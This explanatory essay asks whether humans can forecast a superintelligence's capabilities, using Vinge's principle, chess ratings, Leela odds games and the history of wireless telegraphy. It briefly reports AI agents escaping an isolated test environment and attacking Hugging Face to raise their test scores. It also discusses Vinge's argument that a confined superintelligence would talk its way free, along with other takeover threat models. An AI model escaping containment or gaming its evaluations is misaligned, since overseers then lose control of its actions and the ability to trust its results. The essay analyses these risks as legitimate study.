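# Can humans predict what a superintelligence could do?

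## What is being asked, and the two arguments about it

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans or large human organisations across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers warn that such a system could take control away from humanity or kill everyone, and people who hear the warning tend to ask how a computer program could defeat eight billion people. A common answer is that nobody can know, because a superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of people today as they are of people in 1850, who could not have foreseen a wireless router. Those who give this answer often add that nobody knows the upper limit of what is possible.

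Sceptics still ask how an AI would kill everyone. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a Chicago Sun-Times column, Steinberg asked Google's chatbot Gemini and got a list of categories, such as a badly chosen goal and a loss of human control. In one of them the AI "neutralizes the obstacle", and Steinberg had to ask again how it would do that. Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, grants that an AI has gone rogue, is vastly smarter than people and wants all of them dead, but still asks what happens next and points out that killing every last person is a different task from ending civilisation. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, by Notes from the Circus, makes a more careful demand that anyone who compares humans facing AI with gorillas facing humans identify what the machine can accomplish, and then explain how that becomes power over people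 who may oppose it.

The router comparison is a stock reply with no obvious author. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, make a similar comparison. A review in Lawfare quotes them likening a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Their book also covers sceptics' questions. Its website lists "How could AI beat humanity in a fight?" in *Resources for Chapter 6* and "Isn't there a practical ceiling on how smart something can get?" in *Resources for Chapter 1*.

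### What counts as a superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term common, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the interviewer Yascha Mounk that he uses the term for an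 AI better than the best human at every mental task.

Good and Soares compare the machine with a single person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares it with a hypothetical organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably beat that group on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the group to 2010 technology because otherwise the humans could in principle build a superintelligence first and have it do the task, and no machine would ever count as ahead. Genewein and colleagues regard today's systems as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to meet this standard.

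The choice between these standards matters for the sceptic's question because governments, armies, companies and whole research fields would be defending humanity. A system that only beats the best individual at each task might still lose to them, while one that meets the DeepMind standard out-thinks them by definition. How much thinking that well can achieve remains an open question. Genewein and colleagues describe their superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they decline to promise that it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will with tiny robots.

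Some writers define superintelligence less strictly. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that a system need not beat humans at everything to qualify, since humans took over the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that President Trump uses "superintelligence" as another name for AI in general, but that usage has no bearing on what follows.

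### Capability, choice and result

"What will a superintelligence do?" combines three questions. The first is what the system could bring about if it tried, which is its capability. The second is what it will choose to do, which depends on its goals. The third is what will result, which depends on both and on everything outside the system, including who opposes it, which tools and materials are within reach, and luck. For example, a locksmith is capable of opening a neighbour's front door. Whether he breaks in depends on his character, and whether he manages to rob the house may also depend on whether the neighbour has a dog.

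People who disagree about the danger often disagree about only one of these. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes the capability. It argues that the weakest link is the step from superhuman intelligence to enough power to kill everyone. Jerry Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, disagrees about the result. He has at times argued that something like human-level general intelligence may already exist, but he told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he ranks extinction by AI with the chance that aliens land tomorrow.

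The three questions also differ in how far anyone can predict their answers. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty. So the claim that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do might be true for one question and false for another.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and headroom

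A claim about capability can be an upper bound or a lower bound. An upper bound is a justified statement that a system cannot do more than a certain amount, such as that a one-litre jug holds at most a litre. A lower bound is a justified statement that a system can do at least a certain amount. For example, a cook who served dinner to twelve guests last week can cook for at least twelve. The world record for the mile is a lower bound on how fast humans can run, because it establishes only that someone has run that fast. It is easy to mistake for an upper bound, which would require a reason, perhaps from physiology, why nobody could run faster.

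Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. A good solver can finish a newspaper crossword without a mistake, which leaves no headroom in accuracy but a fair amount in speed. Even a vastly more intelligent system can do only slightly better than the best humans at a task with little headroom, though it might do much better at a task with a lot.

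Genewein and colleagues approach superintelligence in two ways. One is to work up from present systems and trends by extrapolation, though a superintelligence could look nothing like the result. The other is to work down from a mathematical ideal named AIXI, an agent defined as achieving the highest possible average score across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and real systems can only approximate it, so any limit on AIXI's general performance also applies to them.

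The lower bounds have risen fast. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams reported this alongside a post by Meta's chief AI officer that began "Superintelligence is arriving." Genewein and colleagues list other work by AI systems, including a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. AI also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues estimate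 that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost at most about $250,000 in six years. Control of AI systems has been less impressive. The newsletter Telling the Future reports that hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, to get better test scores.

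Most people's lives have changed much less than one might expect from such a list. Smith, who thinks superintelligence has arrived, observes in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that people still commute, sit in front of computers and collect paychecks, and that productivity growth is robust but nothing amazing. Some commentators blame bottlenecks such as governance. Others suspect that intelligence has diminishing returns, so many tasks may have less room for improvement than people had supposed.

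### Where the claim of unknowability comes from

Much of the worry about prediction goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Early in his career he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee made more intelligent by a computer. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, according to the account reprinted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to agree that by extrapolating a technology he had arrived at a character whose thoughts no author could supply.

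Vinge first published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. People usually cite a later version, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk he gave at a symposium in Ohio whose proceedings NASA published as *Vision-21* (1993). He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In physics, a singularity is a point where the equations stop making sense. Vinge used the word for a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into it, as "an opaque wall across the future". He wrote that he could only point to analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, and the one he gave was the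 rise of humankind.

In the same essay, though, Vinge argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. He compared its situation to being confined to a house, with little access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he reasoned, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge confidently predicted the escape but did not say how it would happen.

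He stated the claim more modestly in an email debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hal Finney had already objected to the popular idea that humans would understand their successors no better than insects understand humans. Finney pointed out that a butterfly has no grasp of human society but flees from large animals, including people. This crude model works on the one matter that concerns the butterfly, since some people really are trying to catch it.

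The claim got stronger as it reached a wider public. In January 2015 Tim Urban published a long introduction to superintelligence on the blog Wait But Why, in which he arranged minds on a staircase. A chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper or even grasp that anyone built one; it takes the building for part of nature. In Urban's picture, a machine two steps above humans would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees, and they would fail to comprehend its abilities even if it tried to explain. Urban concluded that "there is no way to know what ASI [artificial superintelligence] will do" or what the consequences will be, and that "anyone who pretends otherwise doesn't understand what superintelligence means."

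That is about as strong as the claim gets, and Urban did not keep to it. Later in the same post, he wrote that superintelligence will yield tremendous power, and treated control of that power and the motive behind it as the critical unknowns. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he said that people might not even be able to understand what a superintelligence had done, which is more about explaining its actions afterwards than predicting them.

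### The two arguments

The reply about the router contains two arguments, which people often give in one breath.

The argument from analogy starts with people in 1850, who could not have foreseen a wireless router and might well have called one impossible. A superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of people today as they are of people in 1850, so people today should expect it to do things they cannot foresee and might well call impossible.

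The argument from unknown upper limits is that nobody knows how much a superintelligence could do, so nobody can rule out any particular feat, including defeating humanity.

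## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Both arguments go from the premise that people cannot foresee certain things to the conclusion that they can predict almost nothing. Chess is a good test of that inference because machines have beaten the best human players for decades and the games are on record.

### Vinge's principle

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM chess program, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including the people who built it, cannot predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle does not apply to tic-tac-toe, because most adults know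 a good reply to every move and even a superintelligence could not outplay them.

Deep Blue's builders did know that it would try to win. Yudkowsky (2008) examines this kind of knowledge in *Belief in Intelligence*. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves, and would guess the same move for either in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore affects only his forecast of the result, in which he gives Kasparov a higher probability of winning. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city, where the passenger cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving.

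A reader replied that there is nothing strange about this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows how warm the room will be next week but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the heating comes on whenever the room gets too cold. Another reader objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable hole, and gravity is not intelligent. But anyone who knows the chance of each bounce can work out where the ball will end up, whereas knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to work out who will win.

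### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An Arbital thought experiment makes this point precise. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both players' moves in any given position, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

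The reason is that your list includes bad moves. Suppose you are a decent player, and on each turn you give a total probability of 2% to moves that look like blunders, in case they are brilliant. RandomBlue then has a 2% chance of playing one each turn, and about a 55% chance of playing at least one over 40 moves (1 − 0.98^40). Deep Blue will play such a move only if its calculations favour it.

If Deep Blue plays a move you gave a 1% chance, you should expect to do worse than you had thought, because Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest and probably found a strength in it that you missed. If RandomBlue plays the same move, its random draw has probably landed on a move you rated low for good reason, and you should expect to win sooner.

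This difference exists only because you cannot calculate far enough ahead. Someone who could work through every line of play would know which moves were blunders and would not need to hedge. Yudkowsky used an earlier version of the experiment in *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008), and wrote that its randomised Kasparov would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make. A commenter pointed out that if Yudkowsky was sure Kasparov would never make a move, he should have given it zero probability, and then the randomised player would never make it either. That is right, but it removes only the few moves that a weak player is sure Kasparov would never make.

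### How confident the forecast can be

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into a forecast. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players get 0.5. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, although Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, notes that in practice such players score slightly under 0.75. For an advantage of 750 points, 10^(−750/400) is about 0.0133, so E is 1/1.0133, or about 0.987. The stronger player should collect nearly 99 points in 100 games, and the forecaster need not know a single move.

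An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the probability of winning. A score of 0.987 could mean 987 wins and 13 losses in a thousand games, or 974 wins and 26 draws. The difference matters to a weaker side that only hopes to survive. Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026) reports that more than 70% of games between elite grandmasters end in draws, and that most rating systems count draws this way without modelling how likely they are. The statistician Mark Glickman has built a system that models the likelihood of a draw.

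A gap of 750 points is close to the apparent gap between the best human and the best programs. The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts the program Leela Chess Zero above 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human, at 2,833. But these ratings come from different scales. A rating describes how someone does against a particular pool of opponents, and top programs mostly play each other. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) shows how much the pool matters. One set of games by a handicapped version of Leela gave a rating of 2,582 on the international federation's scale for fast chess, 2,860 on the website Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com. Treating the lowest and highest of these as ratings on the same scale would imply that the program should score 93% against itself. So 0.987 illustrates how steep the curve is, but it doesn't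 measure how Leela would do against Carlsen.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

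This is Vinge's principle in the form of a proof, and it applies only to someone who predicts every decision. A person who predicts nine decisions out of ten need not be as smart as the system, since the tenth may be the one that wins. A beginner can often predict a grandmaster's move, for instance when the grandmaster has just lost a queen and can take the opponent's queen in return. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

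The proof also applies to a beginner playing Kasparov, but people can still predict that Kasparov will win. Yampolskiy himself observes that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win, "and win it did". He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied simple grid-based programs and found that some processes whose details can only be learned by running every step are still predictable in outline.

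He concludes that unpredictability will forever make perfectly safe AI impossible, but that conclusion needs a further premise. A passenger who cannot foresee the driver's turns is in danger only if some of the possible turns lead somewhere bad and nothing stops the driver from taking them.

Arbital's claim that predicting a chess player's every move requires playing at least as well covers only prediction "without machine aid". A reader of the page asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its computations on paper, and in principle a person could. Someone who runs an exact copy of a chess program a minute ahead of the original can also announce every move in advance while remaining a terrible player. This is consistent with Arbital's claim, because the person and the copy together play as well as the program.

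No one could realistically work out Leela's moves by hand. In one match in January 2025, the chess engine examined up to 30,000 positions per move, typically in about a second and a half, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), a discussion on a computer-chess forum. At one position a second, a person would need more than eight hours to examine 30,000 positions, and each one requires a pass through a neural network. Running a copy of the engine avoids this work, but running a copy of a superintelligence to see what it would do means switching on a superintelligence. The copy would also need the same inputs as the original. In chess those are the opponent's moves, but in the outside world they could be almost anything.

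### What predicting the result requires

To predict the result, a forecaster needs to know what the player wants, know that the position can be won, and have good reason to think the player's advantage is large enough to win.

The prediction about the airport ride depends on the friend wanting the passenger to catch the flight. If he secretly wanted the opposite, his driving skill would make the passenger more likely to miss it. Similarly, the prediction that humanity would lose to a superintelligence assumes that the two are in conflict. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Nick Bostrom suggested forecasting the world after superintelligence from the values of the people who build it. That works only if they succeed in giving it those values. But we can predict some things even without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables.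 We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted the power for.

The advantage also has to be in the right skill and large enough for the task. A chess rating, for example, is no evidence that someone can drive. Regan describes a case where the advantage was too small. A king and queen can force a win against a king and rook, and in 1978 the programmer Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to do it against a computer that defended perfectly. Browne failed at first, then studied the ending at length, tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last that the rules allowed.

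Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. Almost everyone believes that the starting position is a draw. Nobody has proved it, but Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) notes that the vast majority of games between programs are drawn. If the starting position is a draw, not even a superintelligence could force a win from it against a perfect opponent. Deep Blue beat humans because humans make mistakes. In practice, then, whether a position can be won depends on the opponent, and a position that is lost against perfect play may still be winnable against someone who makes mistakes.

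### Rich domains

A domain is rich for a group of thinkers if it is too large and irregular for them to search fully and its known rules do not let them easily rule out outcomes. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for humans. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a child can learn to avoid losing. Chess is far too large to search fully. Regan reports that tables of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces fill 140 terabytes, and a game starts with 32 pieces. But the rules of chess still exclude many outcomes, such as a bishop moving from a light square to a dark one.

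Chess, or even tic-tac-toe, gives players many more options in person than on paper. A player could distract the opponent, bribe the referee, drug the opponent's coffee or move a piece while nobody is looking. Human psychology, the internet and the world as a whole offer even more options. An agent may therefore be easy to predict in one respect and hard to predict in another. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. In the extreme case, called strong uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning plan even if they saw it.

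In a rich domain, people can't prove they are safe by listing the ways they could lose and blocking each one. They also can't look up whether a position is winnable, because no one has tables of perfect play for wars or elections. People who agree that a superintelligence would be hostile and far more capable than humans can therefore still disagree about whether humans could win.

### Chess with a piece missing

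Chess offers a way to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. A player who starts without a knight would lose against perfect play, so any win at knight odds depends on the opponent's mistakes.

Versions of Leela play such games against anyone on Lichess. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs them on his home computers. He reported two matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers an event with slower games. Kaufman isn't neutral, but anyone can replay the games on Lichess. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means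 the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

| Date | Leela plays without | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | a knight | fast games, various | David Navara, grandmaster | lost 3–7 | VnExpress |
| January 2025 | a knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | lost 3.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
| January 2025 | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, world number 2 | won 8.5–0.5 | Blass |
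| May 2025 | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Mid-2025 | a rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| November 2025 | a rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players, up to international master | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| March 2026 | a queen (human gives up a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | lost 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

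In March 2024 a grandmaster could comfortably beat Leela in fast games when given an extra knight. Later that year its developers trained a network specifically for odds games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that it beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. By May 2025 players in the world's top 50 had played 80 very fast games against it at the same odds, scoring only 4% and winning none. Navara's victory had shown only what one version of Leela could not do, and anyone who took it as an upper bound on chess programs was wrong within a year.

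The special network helps because the best move against a perfect opponent is often not the best move against a human. Leela avoids even exchanges, since an army worth 8 points against 9 has better chances than one worth 4 against 5, and it keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. In the Jerusalem games, no human won with an accuracy below 97%, measured by another chess program, and some lost with 92%. The humans who won simplified into endgames they knew how to win, which in effect made the domain less rich.

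Humans do much better when they have more time. Leela's results at rook odds imply a rating of about 2,900 in very fast games against top grandmasters, but only 2,321 in the long games in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that in long games an international master rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 would break even with an extra knight. Leela was moving fast on a home computer in these games, so the estimates are lower bounds on what a chess program could do.

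When Leela plays without its queen, one extra second per move for its opponent can decide the result. In one-minute games without its queen against players rated over 3,000 on Lichess, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. But Kaufman wrote on the forum that the best players come out ahead if they get one extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters also played more than 400 games with that extra second in which Leela started without its queen and they started without a knight. Only Xiong finished with a winning score, and he lost on his first day.

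Under the rules of chess, a player with only a king can never deliver checkmate, however intelligent. For handicaps between a missing knight and a bare king, people have learned only by playing how much material a stronger player can give up and still win, and they still disagree about where that limit will end up. Blass (2025) wrote in October that the Leela team expects a future version to beat top humans in long games when starting without a rook, while he thinks most chess players believe it could not do so even when starting without a knight.

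## What an observer in 1850 could foresee of a wireless router

A physicist in 1850 who tried to foresee a wireless router would have lacked some of the facts that make it work, because nobody had discovered them yet. The weaker player in a chess game, by contrast, knows every rule and loses by failing to calculate far enough. The physicist might have failed to imagine what a router does, to invent one, or to recognise a blueprint as workable, or might have been wrong about what such a device could never do. People who use the router as an analogy usually say only that nobody could have foreseen it, without distinguishing between these failures.

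### What physicists knew in 1850

A wireless router connects the computers in a house to the internet. Cosmos' *How do Wi-Fi and hotspots work?* explains that the router turns electrical signals that stand for 1s and 0s into radio waves, and turns incoming waves back into electrical signals. The data travels in small packets that the receiving machine reassembles. Many routers use waves that vibrate 2.4 billion times a second, so each wave is about 12.5 centimetres long.

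A well-read physicist in 1850 would have known a good deal about electricity. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone had patented an electric telegraph in June 1837, and companies in Britain and the United States were selling telegraph services. Michael Faraday had discovered induction, in which a changing magnetic field makes a current flow in a nearby wire, and had described it in *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, a paper read to the Royal Society in November 1831. During the 1840s James Joule, Julius Mayer and Hermann von Helmholtz had worked out that energy can change form but the total stays the same.

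Hippolyte Fizeau had also measured the speed of light in 1849. He shone a beam between the teeth of a spinning wheel to a mirror eight kilometres away, and sped up the wheel until the returning light came through the next gap. His result, 313,300 kilometres per second, was within about five percent of the correct value, according to the history-of-mathematics website MacTutor. Most physicists thought light was a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, but they did not know that light was an electromagnetic wave.

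Much of what a router needs came later:

| Date | Discovery or invention | Its part in a router |
|---|---|---|
| 1865 | James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism | Predicts electromagnetic waves that travel at the speed of light |
| 1887–88 | Heinrich Hertz produces and detects these waves | The radio link |
| 1900–1926 | Quantum physics | Explains how electrons behave in silicon |
| 1947 | The transistor | The tiny electrical switch from which engineers build chips |
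| 1948 | Claude Shannon's information theory | Gives the most data a noisy channel can carry without errors |
| 1960s | Packet switching | Splits messages into packets that can share a line |

### Imagining a telegraph without wires

The idea of wireless telegraphy is older than the practical telegraph. Fahie (1900), in *A History of Wireless Telegraphy*, traces it to the Spanish physicist Salvà, who suggested in 1795 that if people electrified a patch of ground on Mallorca and another at Alicante, on the mainland, the electricity would cross the sea and make a spark. In 1838 the German telegraph pioneer Carl August Steinheil moved a magnetic needle by sending electricity through 50 feet of bare ground. Samuel Morse sent electricity through the water across an 80-foot canal in 1842, and his assistants later did the same across nearly a mile of the Susquehanna River. Edward Davy, an English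 inventor, described a chain of bells a mile apart that would set each other ringing with only "the plain earth and air" between them.

The physicist could have imagined a telegraph without wires, and might have known someone who was trying to build one. It would have been harder to imagine a device that connects computers, because the nearest thing to a computer in 1850 was Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a general-purpose calculating machine made of cogs, which he never finished. A physicist who knew about both the telegraph and the engine could have pictured two engines exchanging messages by telegraph. It would have been much harder to foresee a family using a router to watch films in separate bedrooms.

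### Inventing one

None of these people used radio. Steinheil and Morse sent a current through the ground or the water much as they would have sent it through a wire, and it spread out and weakened on the way. Morse's colleague Leonard Gale found that the wire along each bank should be three times as long as the river was wide, so signaling across a mile-wide river took about six miles of wire.

Physics known in 1850 also allowed another way to signal without a connecting wire. William Preece, the chief engineer of the British Post Office, later used a current in one long wire to induce a current in a second wire parallel to it, an effect Faraday had described in 1831. To signal across a mile, he needed about a mile of wire on each side. Fahie calls him the first person to construct a practical wireless telegraph. But Preece had more sensitive instruments than anyone in 1850, including the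 telephone, which dates from 1876.

The physicist could not have worked out how a router sends its signals. Inventing radio on purpose requires knowing that a rapidly alternating current gives off waves that cross empty space, and nobody knew that yet. Faraday came closest. In a sealed note he left with the Royal Society in 1832, since published as *Faraday to John George Children and Sealed Note 12 March 1832*, he wrote that magnetic action "requires time" to reach a distant object and compared its spread to ripples on disturbed water. He wanted a dated record in case his experiments proved him right, and the note stayed in the Society's safe for about a century. In 1846 he speculated publicly that light might be a vibration in lines of magnetic force. But he had no equations for such waves and no way to produce them. Hertz produced them forty years later.

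### Recognising the blueprint

Someone shown the plans for a device they could never have invented might still see that it would work, but they may not if it relies on principles they don't know. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They would understand how cold water from a river could help. But if they saw only a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to think it would work. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, then releases that heat outdoors. The fluid gets cold as it expands and evaporates, which cools the room. People at the time did not know how pressure affects temperature and had never heard of an electric motor.

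This is strong uncontainability. The plan relies on facts you don't know, so seeing it in full would not convince you that it works. A surprising chess move is usually less baffling, because the loser can review the game afterwards and work out why the move was good, using rules they already knew.

Strong uncontainability depends on the subject and the observer. The twenty-first century is strongly uncontainable for the eleventh in cooling houses, but not in tic-tac-toe. A physicist in 1850, however, could probably have understood an air conditioner, because Jacob Perkins had patented a compression refrigerator in the 1830s.

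A router would have been much more confusing. The physicist would recognise the copper wires, and perhaps the transformer in the power supply, because Faraday had used something similar in his induction experiments. But the antenna would look like a strip of metal that led nowhere, and physicists thought current needed a complete circuit. The chips would be slivers of grey crystal with no moving parts. If told the box could send a letter through a wall, the physicist would see nothing in the drawing that could do it.

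Even publishing the right theory did not convince everyone. Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865, but according to *Signalling Without Wires*, German scientists took notice of it only after Hertz's experiments more than twenty years later.

In a 1962 chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used a similar test to divide machines into two classes. He imagined showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. The workmanship would astonish them, but they would soon understand how a diesel engine, a steam turbine or a helicopter worked, as long as they did not look too closely at the electrical systems. The second class, which would include a router, contains machines such as televisions, electronic computers, radar installations and nuclear reactors. These would baffle all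 four men because they depend on things like electron beams and atomic fission.

Clarke insisted that complexity had little to do with it, and his best example is simple. Two pieces of uranium-235 do nothing when held apart, but if they are brought together suddenly, they release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal. A scientist told this in 1890 would have called it magic. Clarke thought that almost all scientists would still have laughed at the idea as late as 1940. Those who expected to release nuclear energy at all mostly pictured complicated electrical machines.

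He went too far in claiming that no scientist could ever have predicted it. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, though he did not know which element would sustain one. Szilard knew about radioactivity and the neutron, so he was missing far less of the necessary knowledge than the scientist of 1890.

The number of years between two people is therefore a poor guide to how well one would understand the other's machines. Tim Urban measures progress by how far into the future you would have to bring someone for the shock to kill them. In the talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, he doubted that Leonardo would die if George Washington brought him from 1500 to 1750, and suggested fetching a hunter-gatherer instead. Leonardo could have understood most of what was new after those 250 years, but a leading physicist could not have made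 sense of a bomb from only fifty years in the future.

### What had changed by 1892

After Hertz showed that electromagnetic waves exist, people could predict much more about the mechanism. In *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, a magazine article from February 1892, William Crookes pointed out that waves a yard or more long pass easily through walls and London fog, and concluded that telegraphy without wires was possible. He listed what was still missing: better ways of generating waves of a chosen length, more sensitive receivers that would respond only to certain wavelengths, and a way of aiming the waves. He suggested that two friends could agree on a wavelength of, for example, 50 yards, adjust their instruments to ignore anything outside the range from 45 to 55, and write in code in case somebody found their wavelength. Modern routers use agreed channels and encrypt what they send,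 and many aim their signals at the receiving device.

Crookes managed this without knowing what electricity was. He began *Some Possibilities of Electricity* by admitting how little anyone knew about it. Experts disagreed about whether it was a kind of matter or a form of energy, and whether there was one electricity or two.

He did have experiments to draw on. People could already signal without wires over a few hundred yards, and some years earlier he had seen David Hughes send messages wirelessly from one part of a house to another. Hughes had started this work in 1879, eight years before Hertz, and was very likely using radio waves, but he became discouraged and stopped. His case shows that an inventor can stumble on a mechanism before the physics is settled, though nobody could have counted on it.

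In the same article, Crookes proposed that electricians should try to control the weather, perhaps by concentrating England's rain into fewer days. He had no experiments to support this idea, and no one has achieved it.

The public was further behind. In November 1892 Preece tested his wireless telegraph at Cardiff, using a physical principle that was six decades old. The Spectator's *A Dreamy View of Mr. Preece's Experiment* described the results as far beyond what people were used to considering "the limits of the possible", although its writer had heard of Crookes's article, published nine months earlier.

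### What had changed by 1900

Guglielmo Marconi's radio experiments then made wireless telegraphy fashionable. In February 1897 the physicist William Ayrton told an audience in London that people would one day call a friend without knowing where he was, and hear him answer from the bottom of a coal mine or the middle of the Pacific. If he didn't answer, they might conclude that he was dead. This is a fair description of a mobile phone. But Fahie quotes a speaker in the House of Commons who apparently confused radio with X-rays, and advised the Post Office not to lay too many telephone wires until it knew what would come of the "Rontgen form of telegraph".

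The best-known forecasts of the period appeared in *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (Watkins, 1900), a *Ladies' Home Journal* article by the journalist John Elfreth Watkins, who said he had asked leading scientists and scholars about the next hundred years in their own fields. Watkins predicted that doctors would use invisible rays to see a living heart beating inside the chest. His list, transcribed and annotated in the blog post *Predictions from 1900* (Playing in the World Game), also includes several things that people now do through a router. He predicted that wireless telephones would span the world, so that a man in the middle of the Atlantic could talk to his wife in Chicago without an operator. Newspapers would print photographs of a battle in China within an hour, and cameras linked to screens thousands of miles away would show American audiences the coronations of European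 kings, with sound.

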